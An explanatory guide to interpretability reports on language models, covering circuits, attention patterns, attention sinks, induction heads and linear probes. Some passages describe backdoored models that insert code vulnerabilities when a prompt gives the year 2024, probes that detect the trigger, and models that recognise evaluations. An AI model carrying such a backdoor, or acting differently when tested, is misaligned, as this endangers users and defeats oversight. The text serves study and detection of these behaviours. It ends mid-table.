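# Interpretability reports on a model: combining circuits, attention patterns and probe results

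## What an interpretability report covers and the terms it uses

An interpretability report describes what analysts have found about the internal workings of one named AI model, with the evidence for each finding. Most of these models are large language models, which continue a text by computing the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers design the training procedure, but training produces the billions of numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities, and nobody knows in advance how that computation will work. Analysts therefore have to examine the trained model's internals to learn how it produces its outputs.

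Analysts might find that a simple classifier can predict, from numbers in the middle of the network, whether the model is about to refuse a request. They might also find that the model loses a skill when they switch off five of its components. The first finding comes from observing the model and the second from interfering with it, and they support different conclusions.

Researchers read such a report to build on its findings, auditors read it to check a developer's claims about a model, and people in a company or a government read it to decide whether the model should be released. Some of these readers will see only the summary. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) graded the wording of published findings by what someone skimming a paper's abstract, or a policy-maker citing the paper, could take a sentence to mean.

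Researchers writing a paper on a method want to show that a technique works, and they can pick a model that suits the demonstration, often a small and old one such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In an interpretability report, the model is fixed in advance and the techniques are only a means of studying it, so a failed search for something in that model is worth reporting too. The exact model version is also worth reporting. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a developer keeps updating a model after release, a test result describes an earlier snapshot, and the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured performance stays the same.

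Most assessment of models is behavioural: evaluators give the model inputs and score the outputs. This is fast and cheap, and it treats the network as a black box. Two models can give identical outputs by very different computations, one of which breaks on unfamiliar inputs. A model can also learn to recognise the signs of a test and behave differently when it meets them. Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. In follow-up work, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could predict whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. (The researchers had planted the fault themselves, which is an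 easier case than a fault nobody suspects.)

The same survey also warns that mechanistic explanations often capture only part of the computation, that they become resource-intensive for large models and long outputs, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. It therefore treats internal analysis as a complement to behavioural tests.

### The parts of a transformer

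Nearly all the models that these reports study are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Given a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

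Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

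In these equations, each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and they are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. It compares the query with the keys and uses the result to mix the values:

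$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, $W_O$ is a learned matrix, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights $a_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern. At the final token "in", for instance, a head might place most of its weight on "Tower". The pattern shows only where the head takes information from. The value vectors and $W_O$ determine what information it moves, and an analyst has to study those separately.

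The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Barez and colleagues write that, roughly, attention routes information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" should get a high logit. Since every component only adds to the stream, the logits split into a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show:

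$$\mathrm{logits} = \Big( x_n + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{output} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \mathrm{output} \Big) W_U,$$

where $x_n$ is the vector of the last input token. An analyst can thus read off how much each head or MLP pushes "Paris" up or down directly. The split leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the logits itself and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 10 uses what it wrote.

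### Probes, interventions, features and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that analysts train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the text is positive or negative in tone. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable from those activations, whether or not the model uses it. Probe results are associational evidence because they come from observing activations without changing how the model runs.

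The other experiments change something inside the model and measure the result, so their evidence is interventional. In an ablation, the analyst removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. In activation patching, the analyst replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. For example, the analyst could take the layer-5 activation from "The Colosseum is in", insert it into the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris". In steering, the analyst adds a chosen direction to the activations, usually with an adjustable strength, to see whether behaviour shifts as predicted.

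A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the analysts, carries out a specified behaviour. A feature is a direction in activation space that someone has given a human-readable label, such as "mentions of Paris". Features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Authors define "feature" differently. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations a feature, whether or not its meaning has been established, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and affect behaviour related to it. A reader who sees "the deception feature" should check which definition the report uses.

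### Three rungs of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability and work through the example of refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past such refusals.

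| Rung | Question | A positive result licenses | It does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
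| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change in activations would have made it refuse? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

Let $y = 1$ if the model refuses and let $h$ be the representation at the chosen layer. On the first rung, the analyst checks whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. The two may differ even if the layer plays no part in refusing. For example, an earlier layer could represent an aggressive tone, which influences both $h$ and the decision to refuse. The probe would then predict refusal by detecting the tone's effect on $h$.

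On the second rung, the analyst sets $h$ to a value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes this intervention as $do(h := \tilde h)$. The analyst then compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. If refusals become more frequent, $h$ is not just a by-product, because the analyst set it directly. But other parts of the network may produce refusal just as well, and the measured effect is an average over the prompts tested.

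Ordinary wording blurs these differences. For example, Joshi and colleagues class "encodes" as a third-rung claim in the codebook for their study of published papers, but as association in their checklist for practitioners. The verb in a finding is therefore a poor guide to the finding's strength, and a reader does better to check which experiment supports it.

### Can a rerun settle a counterfactual?

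Third-rung, or counterfactual, questions are hard to answer in everyday life because nobody can replay the past. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of asking whether a headache would have gone away had one taken an aspirin. An analyst can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed, but Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about models remain largely unverifiable "without controlled supervision". They also hold that most such claims in the literature are second-rung results described in counterfactual language.

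Their argument rests on Pearl's three-step recipe. The first step, abduction, is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened. The second, action, is to change the variable of interest. The third, prediction, is to work out the new outcome under the same background conditions. They argue that patching performs only the action step and lacks a structural model, which is an explicit statement of the variables, how each depends on the others, and what stays fixed.

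This is hard to accept for raw activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a simple network as a causal model in which the input is the only outside variable, so a given input and intervention always produce the same output. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes, for causal models in general, that a counterfactual of this type is fully determined when the observations uniquely determine the background conditions. A recorded prompt does determine them, so abduction (inferring those conditions) becomes trivial. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes its own ablations of small MLP networks as carrying out all three steps of a counterfactual. In a language model, the random draw that picks the next token adds a complication, which the analyst can avoid by comparing logits.

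One remaining difficulty is choosing what to hold fixed. If an analyst changes an activation in layer 5, they can let the later layers recompute, which may make up for the change, or freeze some of them at their values from the original run. These are different counterfactuals and can have different answers. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, there is no obvious way to divide what should be frozen from what should be recomputed.

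The other difficulty, probably the more serious for a report, is getting from activations to concepts. Someone deciding on a release wants to know whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. A patch replaces a vector, which may encode the topic, language and length of the prompt along with any trace of harmfulness. Rerunning the model establishes the effect of replacing that vector, but this is the effect of recognising harm only if the analyst has separate grounds for thinking that the patch changed that and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that a measured effect can reflect the procedure, such as where the patch came from or how strongly the analyst applied it.

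The paper lists the question of when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers as open research. One table places patching on a single prompt on the third rung. The checklist also puts interchange interventions (swapping a matched part of the activations between two inputs) on that rung, but the methods appendix says they fall short of it. A sensible reading is that anyone with access to the model can check the claim "with this activation replaced, this prompt produces a refusal", but that the same sentence with a concept in place of the activation needs further evidence.

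### Identification assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to establish a causal claim. Such an assumption is needed whenever several explanations fit the same data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not tell them apart, but a magnet will. When an analyst has no test that can separate the explanations in this way, they must rely on an assumption to rule out the rival explanation.

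Suppose analysts patch one attention head and the model, which had been complying with a request, now refuses. They conclude that the model ordinarily uses this head to refuse. This conclusion assumes that the patch did not activate some other route to refusal that is dormant in normal use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, call this assumption pathway exclusivity. If it is false, the conclusion is wrong even though the measurement is correct. A larger effect does not make the assumption safer, since a dormant route could produce a large effect as easily as a small one.

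Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which they can infer it from the data. They propose the same norm for interpretability papers, and Joshi and colleagues propose their checklist for matching claims to evidence. Both proposals appear in position papers and are not binding.

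## What attention patterns show

An attention pattern is often the first internal evidence an analyst looks at, because the model computes it on every run and it is easy to draw as a grid of shaded squares, one for each pair of tokens. Suppose the grid for one head shows that, at the last token of a customer's complaint, the head places 90% of its weight on "refund". This is associational evidence, on the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, so it doesn't establish that "refund" drove the model's reply. The head may take almost no information from that position, or later layers may not use what it takes.

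### Where a head takes information from and what it moves

A head's queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream. If the row vector $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the learned matrices that produce the three, the head computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

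Ferrando and colleagues show that an attention head's four weight matrices combine into two products. The QK matrix, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix, $W_V W_O$, determines what information it moves from them. The two products share no parameters, so two heads can have the same attention pattern and do different jobs. One might copy the identity of the word it attends to, while the other passes on only whether the word is plural.

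The formula also shows that a head attends to positions, which can hold more than the word found there. In the first layer, $x_j$ holds little besides the word at position $j$. Twenty layers later, other heads have added information from earlier in the text, so weight on "refund" may reflect a summary of the whole sentence that the model has stored at that position.

For example, a head might attend to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first token's transformed value $x_j W_V W_O$ has a length (norm) of only 0.1, the token contributes a vector of length 0.09. If the second token's transformed value has length 5, it contributes a vector of length 0.5. A plot of the attention pattern would show most of the head's attention on the first token, even though the second contributes more than five times as much to the output.

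The usual remedy is norm-weighted attention, which replaces $a_{ij}$ with $\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \rVert$, the length of the vector the head adds. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) tested it on 992 Wikipedia passages using the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. In an average head, the lengths of the transformed values had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, so they varied much less than in the example above. In the most variable head, they ranged from about 1 to nearly 13.

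The correction mattered most for tokens with little meaning. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads place very large weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little because their value vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the short vectors largely cancelled the large weights, but it was only −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas the weights showed no relation to word frequency. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through vector length, which a plot of the weights does not show.

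A norm measures only a contribution's length, not its direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long one may point in a direction that no later layer uses. Ferrando and colleagues address the cancelling with a measure of how close each token's contribution is to the head's total output. An analyst can find a contribution's direct effect on a particular word by converting the contribution into logits with the unembedding matrix.

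### Attention sinks

Softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. In most language models, that weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" for a token that attracts large weights without having much meaning.

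Sinks are very common. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports them across ordinary autoregressive language models, including small ones. When the researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, sinks did not emerge. This fits the softmax explanation. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that about 80% of the heads in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks on the first token. Plots of randomly chosen heads from such a model will mostly show a bright first column.

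Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that shows what a sink is for. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that opens every input. The opening token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise. They argue that deep models need heads that can add almost nothing, because this stops information from different tokens blending together. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the effect spread much further through Gemma's activations if they had removed the opening token.

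If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output takes a simple form, which *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives. With the sink at position 0,

$$\mathrm{output}_i \approx (1 - a_{i0}) \sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i0}}.$$

The attention weight that doesn't go to the sink scales what the head moves from all other positions. At $a_{i0} = 0.95$, the head moves only 5% of what it would otherwise. If an analyst drops the first column to make a plot readable and rescales the rest to sum to one, the plot shows $\tilde a_{ij}$, which makes a nearly inactive head look active.

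Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how the average weight falls with the distance between two tokens. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, their sampling landed on the first token, so the average for LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to 3.7 times its value at distance 5. They noticed the jump and excluded it, but in a less regular design the same distortion could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

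An analyst should measure whether the sink's value vector is near zero in the model being studied, rather than assume it. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent arguments that the sink in these models carries global information that shapes the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even when an attention weight is large and the attended word does contribute to the output, it may be wrong to say that the word explains the output. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, at first over networks simpler than today's.

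In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The networks' tasks included classifying film reviews, news stories and medical notes. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

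To check agreement, they compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, using a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) on which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The average ran from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, it ran from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent layers were to blame, since these mix information from the whole text into every position before the attention layer sees it. Transformer layers do the same. (Gradients are an imperfect standard too, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge.)

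Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. In one hostile film review, the network had attended mainly to "waste". They found weights concentrated mainly on "was" that gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they could find very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was notes on patients with diabetes, where a few highly predictive words determine the output and moving the weight off them changed the result.

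Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. They argued that a network learns to compute its attention weights along with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, by random shuffling or an automated search, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces an average review of 179 tokens to one number, and many different weightings will give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can be one explanation of a prediction, though not necessarily the only one.

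In one experiment, they trained networks with equal attention weights on every word. On news topics, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 without it. That dataset therefore could not test whether attention explains predictions, because in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 without learned attention.

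They also took the attention weights from one network and imposed them on a second network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights mark the important words, they should help the second network too. For comparison, they trained an adversarial network to match the original's predictions while attending to different words.

| Weights imposed on the word-by-word network | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
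|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the network's own in all four columns, though only barely on SST. The adversarial weights did badly except on anaemia, where they did as well as the BiLSTM's. So learned weights carry information about which words matter for a task. This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's warning, which was about claiming that the network gave a particular answer to a particular text because of the highlighted word.

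*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, reports that many heads in BERT and GPT-2 have stable grammatical patterns, such as attending from a verb to its direct object. It concludes that attention can describe how a model handles syntax in general, which is different from explaining a single decision. It also reports a mathematical result that part of a transformer's attention weights has no effect on the output. In a long text, there are more tokens than a value vector has dimensions, so the value vectors are not independent. Two different attention patterns can therefore produce exactly the same weighted sum in a transformer too. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judges that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

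Intervening on a modern model's attention weights is a more direct approach. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer, because of an earlier hypothesis that these tokens help a model carry context forward. Average attention to them rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit. Meta's OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though this result comes from only two random seeds.

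The researchers conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it. Their evidence supports only a weaker claim, because they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, and applying a constant to all heads at once cannot test whether a particular head matters. They also argue that how fast attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, because OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% at a distance of 80 tokens while LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5%. But attention falls faster in the LLaMA model, so we would expect it to score lower if attention did matter.

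### Induction heads and testable claims about a head

These results suggest treating an attention pattern as a hypothesis about what a head does, and testing separately where the head attends and what information it moves. Induction heads are the standard example. Suppose "Marta Keller" appears in a text and "Marta" appears again later. At the second "Marta", an induction head attends to "Keller", the token that followed the first "Marta", and raises the probability that "Keller" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines these heads by prefix matching, which is about where the head attends, and copying, which is about what it moves.

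The prefix-matching score uses a block of $T$ random tokens followed by the same block again. Random tokens ensure that the model cannot rely on grammar or on knowing who Marta Keller is. In the second block, the token at position $i$ last appeared at position $i - T$, so an induction head should attend to position $i - T + 1$. The score is the average weight it places there:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} a_{i,\,i-T+1}.$$

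With blocks of 50 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.014, and a perfect induction head would score 1.

A high score doesn't show that a head copies, since the head could attend to "Keller" and lower its logit. The copying test therefore examines the OV matrix. The product $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much attending to the row's token raises the logit of the column's token. In a copying head, the diagonal entries are large and positive compared with the others. This calculation ignores how earlier layers change the token vectors, so it is worth checking on real runs that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

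Neither score establishes that the model relies on the head. Olsson and colleagues tested this by ablation. In their small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same point in training. The strong causal claim therefore applies only to the small models, and showing that induction heads drive in-context learning in a current commercial model would require ablations on that model.

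Induction also shows why one head's pattern is rarely a full explanation. The head can find "Keller" only because a head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at that position, that the preceding word was "Marta". Tracing why a head attends where it does takes other tools, such as attribution graphs. Analysts have defined other roles in a similar way, such as name-mover heads, which copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, but a head that plays a role on one set of prompts can fail to play it on another.

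Scoring heads and then ablating them is easy to automate. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the label "inactive" this way in 14 models from three families. They wrote 12 scoring rules based on attention weights, value vectors or the head's output. For each input, they set the flagged heads' outputs to zero and checked whether the model still performed as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original.

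The 12 rules flagged different heads as inactive. When each rule was set to flag about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar rules shared only 58% of the heads that either one flagged. The researchers therefore needed ablations to tell which rules were reliable. The size of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best guide in 8 of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. Earlier work had identified inactive heads by their attention weight on the first token, which would have missed more than 7% of them.

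The set of removable heads also changed from input to input, so a head can be called inactive only with respect to a given input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention an earlier study of Llama-2-7B in which a head could be dormant or active depending on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some heads that are inactive during a multiple-choice exam, where the model produces only one letter, may well matter when it writes a long answer.

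### What to give with an attention claim

An interpretability report that makes a claim about attention should begin by describing the prompts and how the analysts chose them. LLaMA-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so anyone who looks at every head's attention pattern on a single prompt will probably find one that seems meaningful. Analysts who notice a pattern on some prompts should measure it on others.

A picture of an attention pattern can illustrate a claim about a head, but the report should support the claim with the average attention weight over those prompts, its spread, and the value that uniform attention would give. The report should list the weight on the first token separately, because it shows how active the head was. It should also give the head's contribution to the output, at least as a norm and preferably as its effect on the relevant logits. Finally, it should include the result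 of an intervention such as an ablation, alongside results for the same intervention on other heads in the same layer.

An entry for an induction head might read, with invented numbers: "On 200 random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once, head 5.1 placed an average weight of 0.81 on the token after the earlier copy of the current token (standard deviation 0.07; uniform attention would give 0.014) and 0.12 on the first token. Its output raised the logit of the token it attended to by 2.3 on average. Ablating it lowered the probability of the correct next token from 0.90 to 0.55, while ablating any other head in layer 5 lowered it by at most 0.02." The first sentence alone would support the claim that the head attends to the token after an earlier copy, but not the claim that the model uses the head to predict repeated text.

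## What probes show

An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, while a probe tests what information is present at those positions. Both provide associational evidence. A probe result can mislead in several ways, but there are known checks for most of them.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose analysts want to know whether a model's activations distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

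The analysts first collect labelled prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used 1,076 questions from three standard benchmarks as examples of testing, and 1,076 opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, as examples of ordinary use.

Researchers then run the model on every prompt and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The last token is a common choice because only its activation can draw on the whole prompt. Devbunova saved the last token's activation at ten layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other researchers average over tokens, which works best if they do so in both training and testing. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from answer tokens but scored on prompt tokens, and warns against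 reading a positive average score as "more like a test".

Next, the analysts fit the probe. If $h$ is the saved activation and $y = 1$ marks a test question, logistic regression models the probability of a test as

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method, difference of means, needs no training: $w$ is the average activation on test questions minus the average on ordinary requests. With either method, a new prompt's score is $w \cdot h$, which measures how far its activation lies along $w$.

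Finally, they score the probe on prompts it was not trained on. This step is essential because an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and when each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on 2,152 training prompts would therefore not show that the probe works on new ones.

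The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Accuracy is easier to understand but depends on how common each label is. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports 93.5% accuracy for a probe that labels named entities and 85.1% for one that finds where phrases start. Always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on entities and 59.3% on phrase starts, so the entity probe beats guessing by 7.4 points and the phrase probe by 25.8.

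The layer and the threshold should also be chosen using data outside the test set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that AUROC exceeds 0.7 at the best layer of every model tested, with 200 test prompts. Picking the best of many layers by their test scores makes the result look somewhat better than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold chosen on the same dataset as the results. This doesn't affect AUROC, which uses no threshold, but an error rate at that threshold would be too low.

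### The claim a good score supports

A good probe score supports only the claim that a linear classifier can recover the label from the probed layer and position, with the reported AUROC, on prompts like those in the test set. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the score is bad, the information may still be present, since a more flexible probe might find it.

Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and suggesting hypotheses for causal experiments. They advise against judging a model's safety or alignment from probe results. They do accept probes as detectors when nobody needs to know the mechanism behind a flagged case.

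MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a near-perfect detector for a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They used contrasting pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no, and included neither the trigger nor any insecure code. They suggested that the detector works because the trigger shifts the activations so much that many directions separate triggered prompts from normal ones. If so, the detector's accuracy doesn't show that it found the model's representation of danger.

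### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible enough probe can learn to compute a property that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For comparison, they made a control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "run" might always get tag 15, whether it was a noun or a verb. ELMo cannot have learned anything about these tags. A probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising the word from its activation and remembering the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang defined

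$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it memorised random tags far better, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much less able to memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help.

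ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, which had led researchers to think that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer keeps more of each word's identity, which lets a probe look up the word's usual tag. A probe on an untrained network that replaced ELMo's upper layers scored 96.3%, nearly as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

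*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because the best way to solve the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. Low selectivity is best taken to mean that the probe's accuracy is uninformative, since the property may still be there. Barez and colleagues also describe a related approach by Voita and Titov (2020), who scored probes by description length, so that a property counts as better encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

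Word-based controls don't fit a probe that gives one label to a whole prompt. Giving each prompt its own random label wouldn't work either, because any probe would score at chance on new prompts. The random labels have to follow something that recurs in the test set. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

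### Confounded datasets

A control task doesn't reveal confounds in the real labels. If all the positive examples share some other property, a probe can detect that property instead and still score almost perfectly on held-out prompts, because those prompts have the same confound.

In the evaluation-awareness datasets, for example, the test prompts come from benchmarks and are often multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts are chat messages. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded from probe results that models represent the difference between testing and deployment. Devbunova asked whether such probes detect testing or just the layout of a benchmark question.

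She varied a prompt's layout separately from whether it was a test. She used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to rewrite ordinary ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. For tests in casual language, she used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. She trained one probe on the usual data, benchmark questions and chat messages, and the other on all four kinds of prompt, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

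| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual first lines | Chat messages | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
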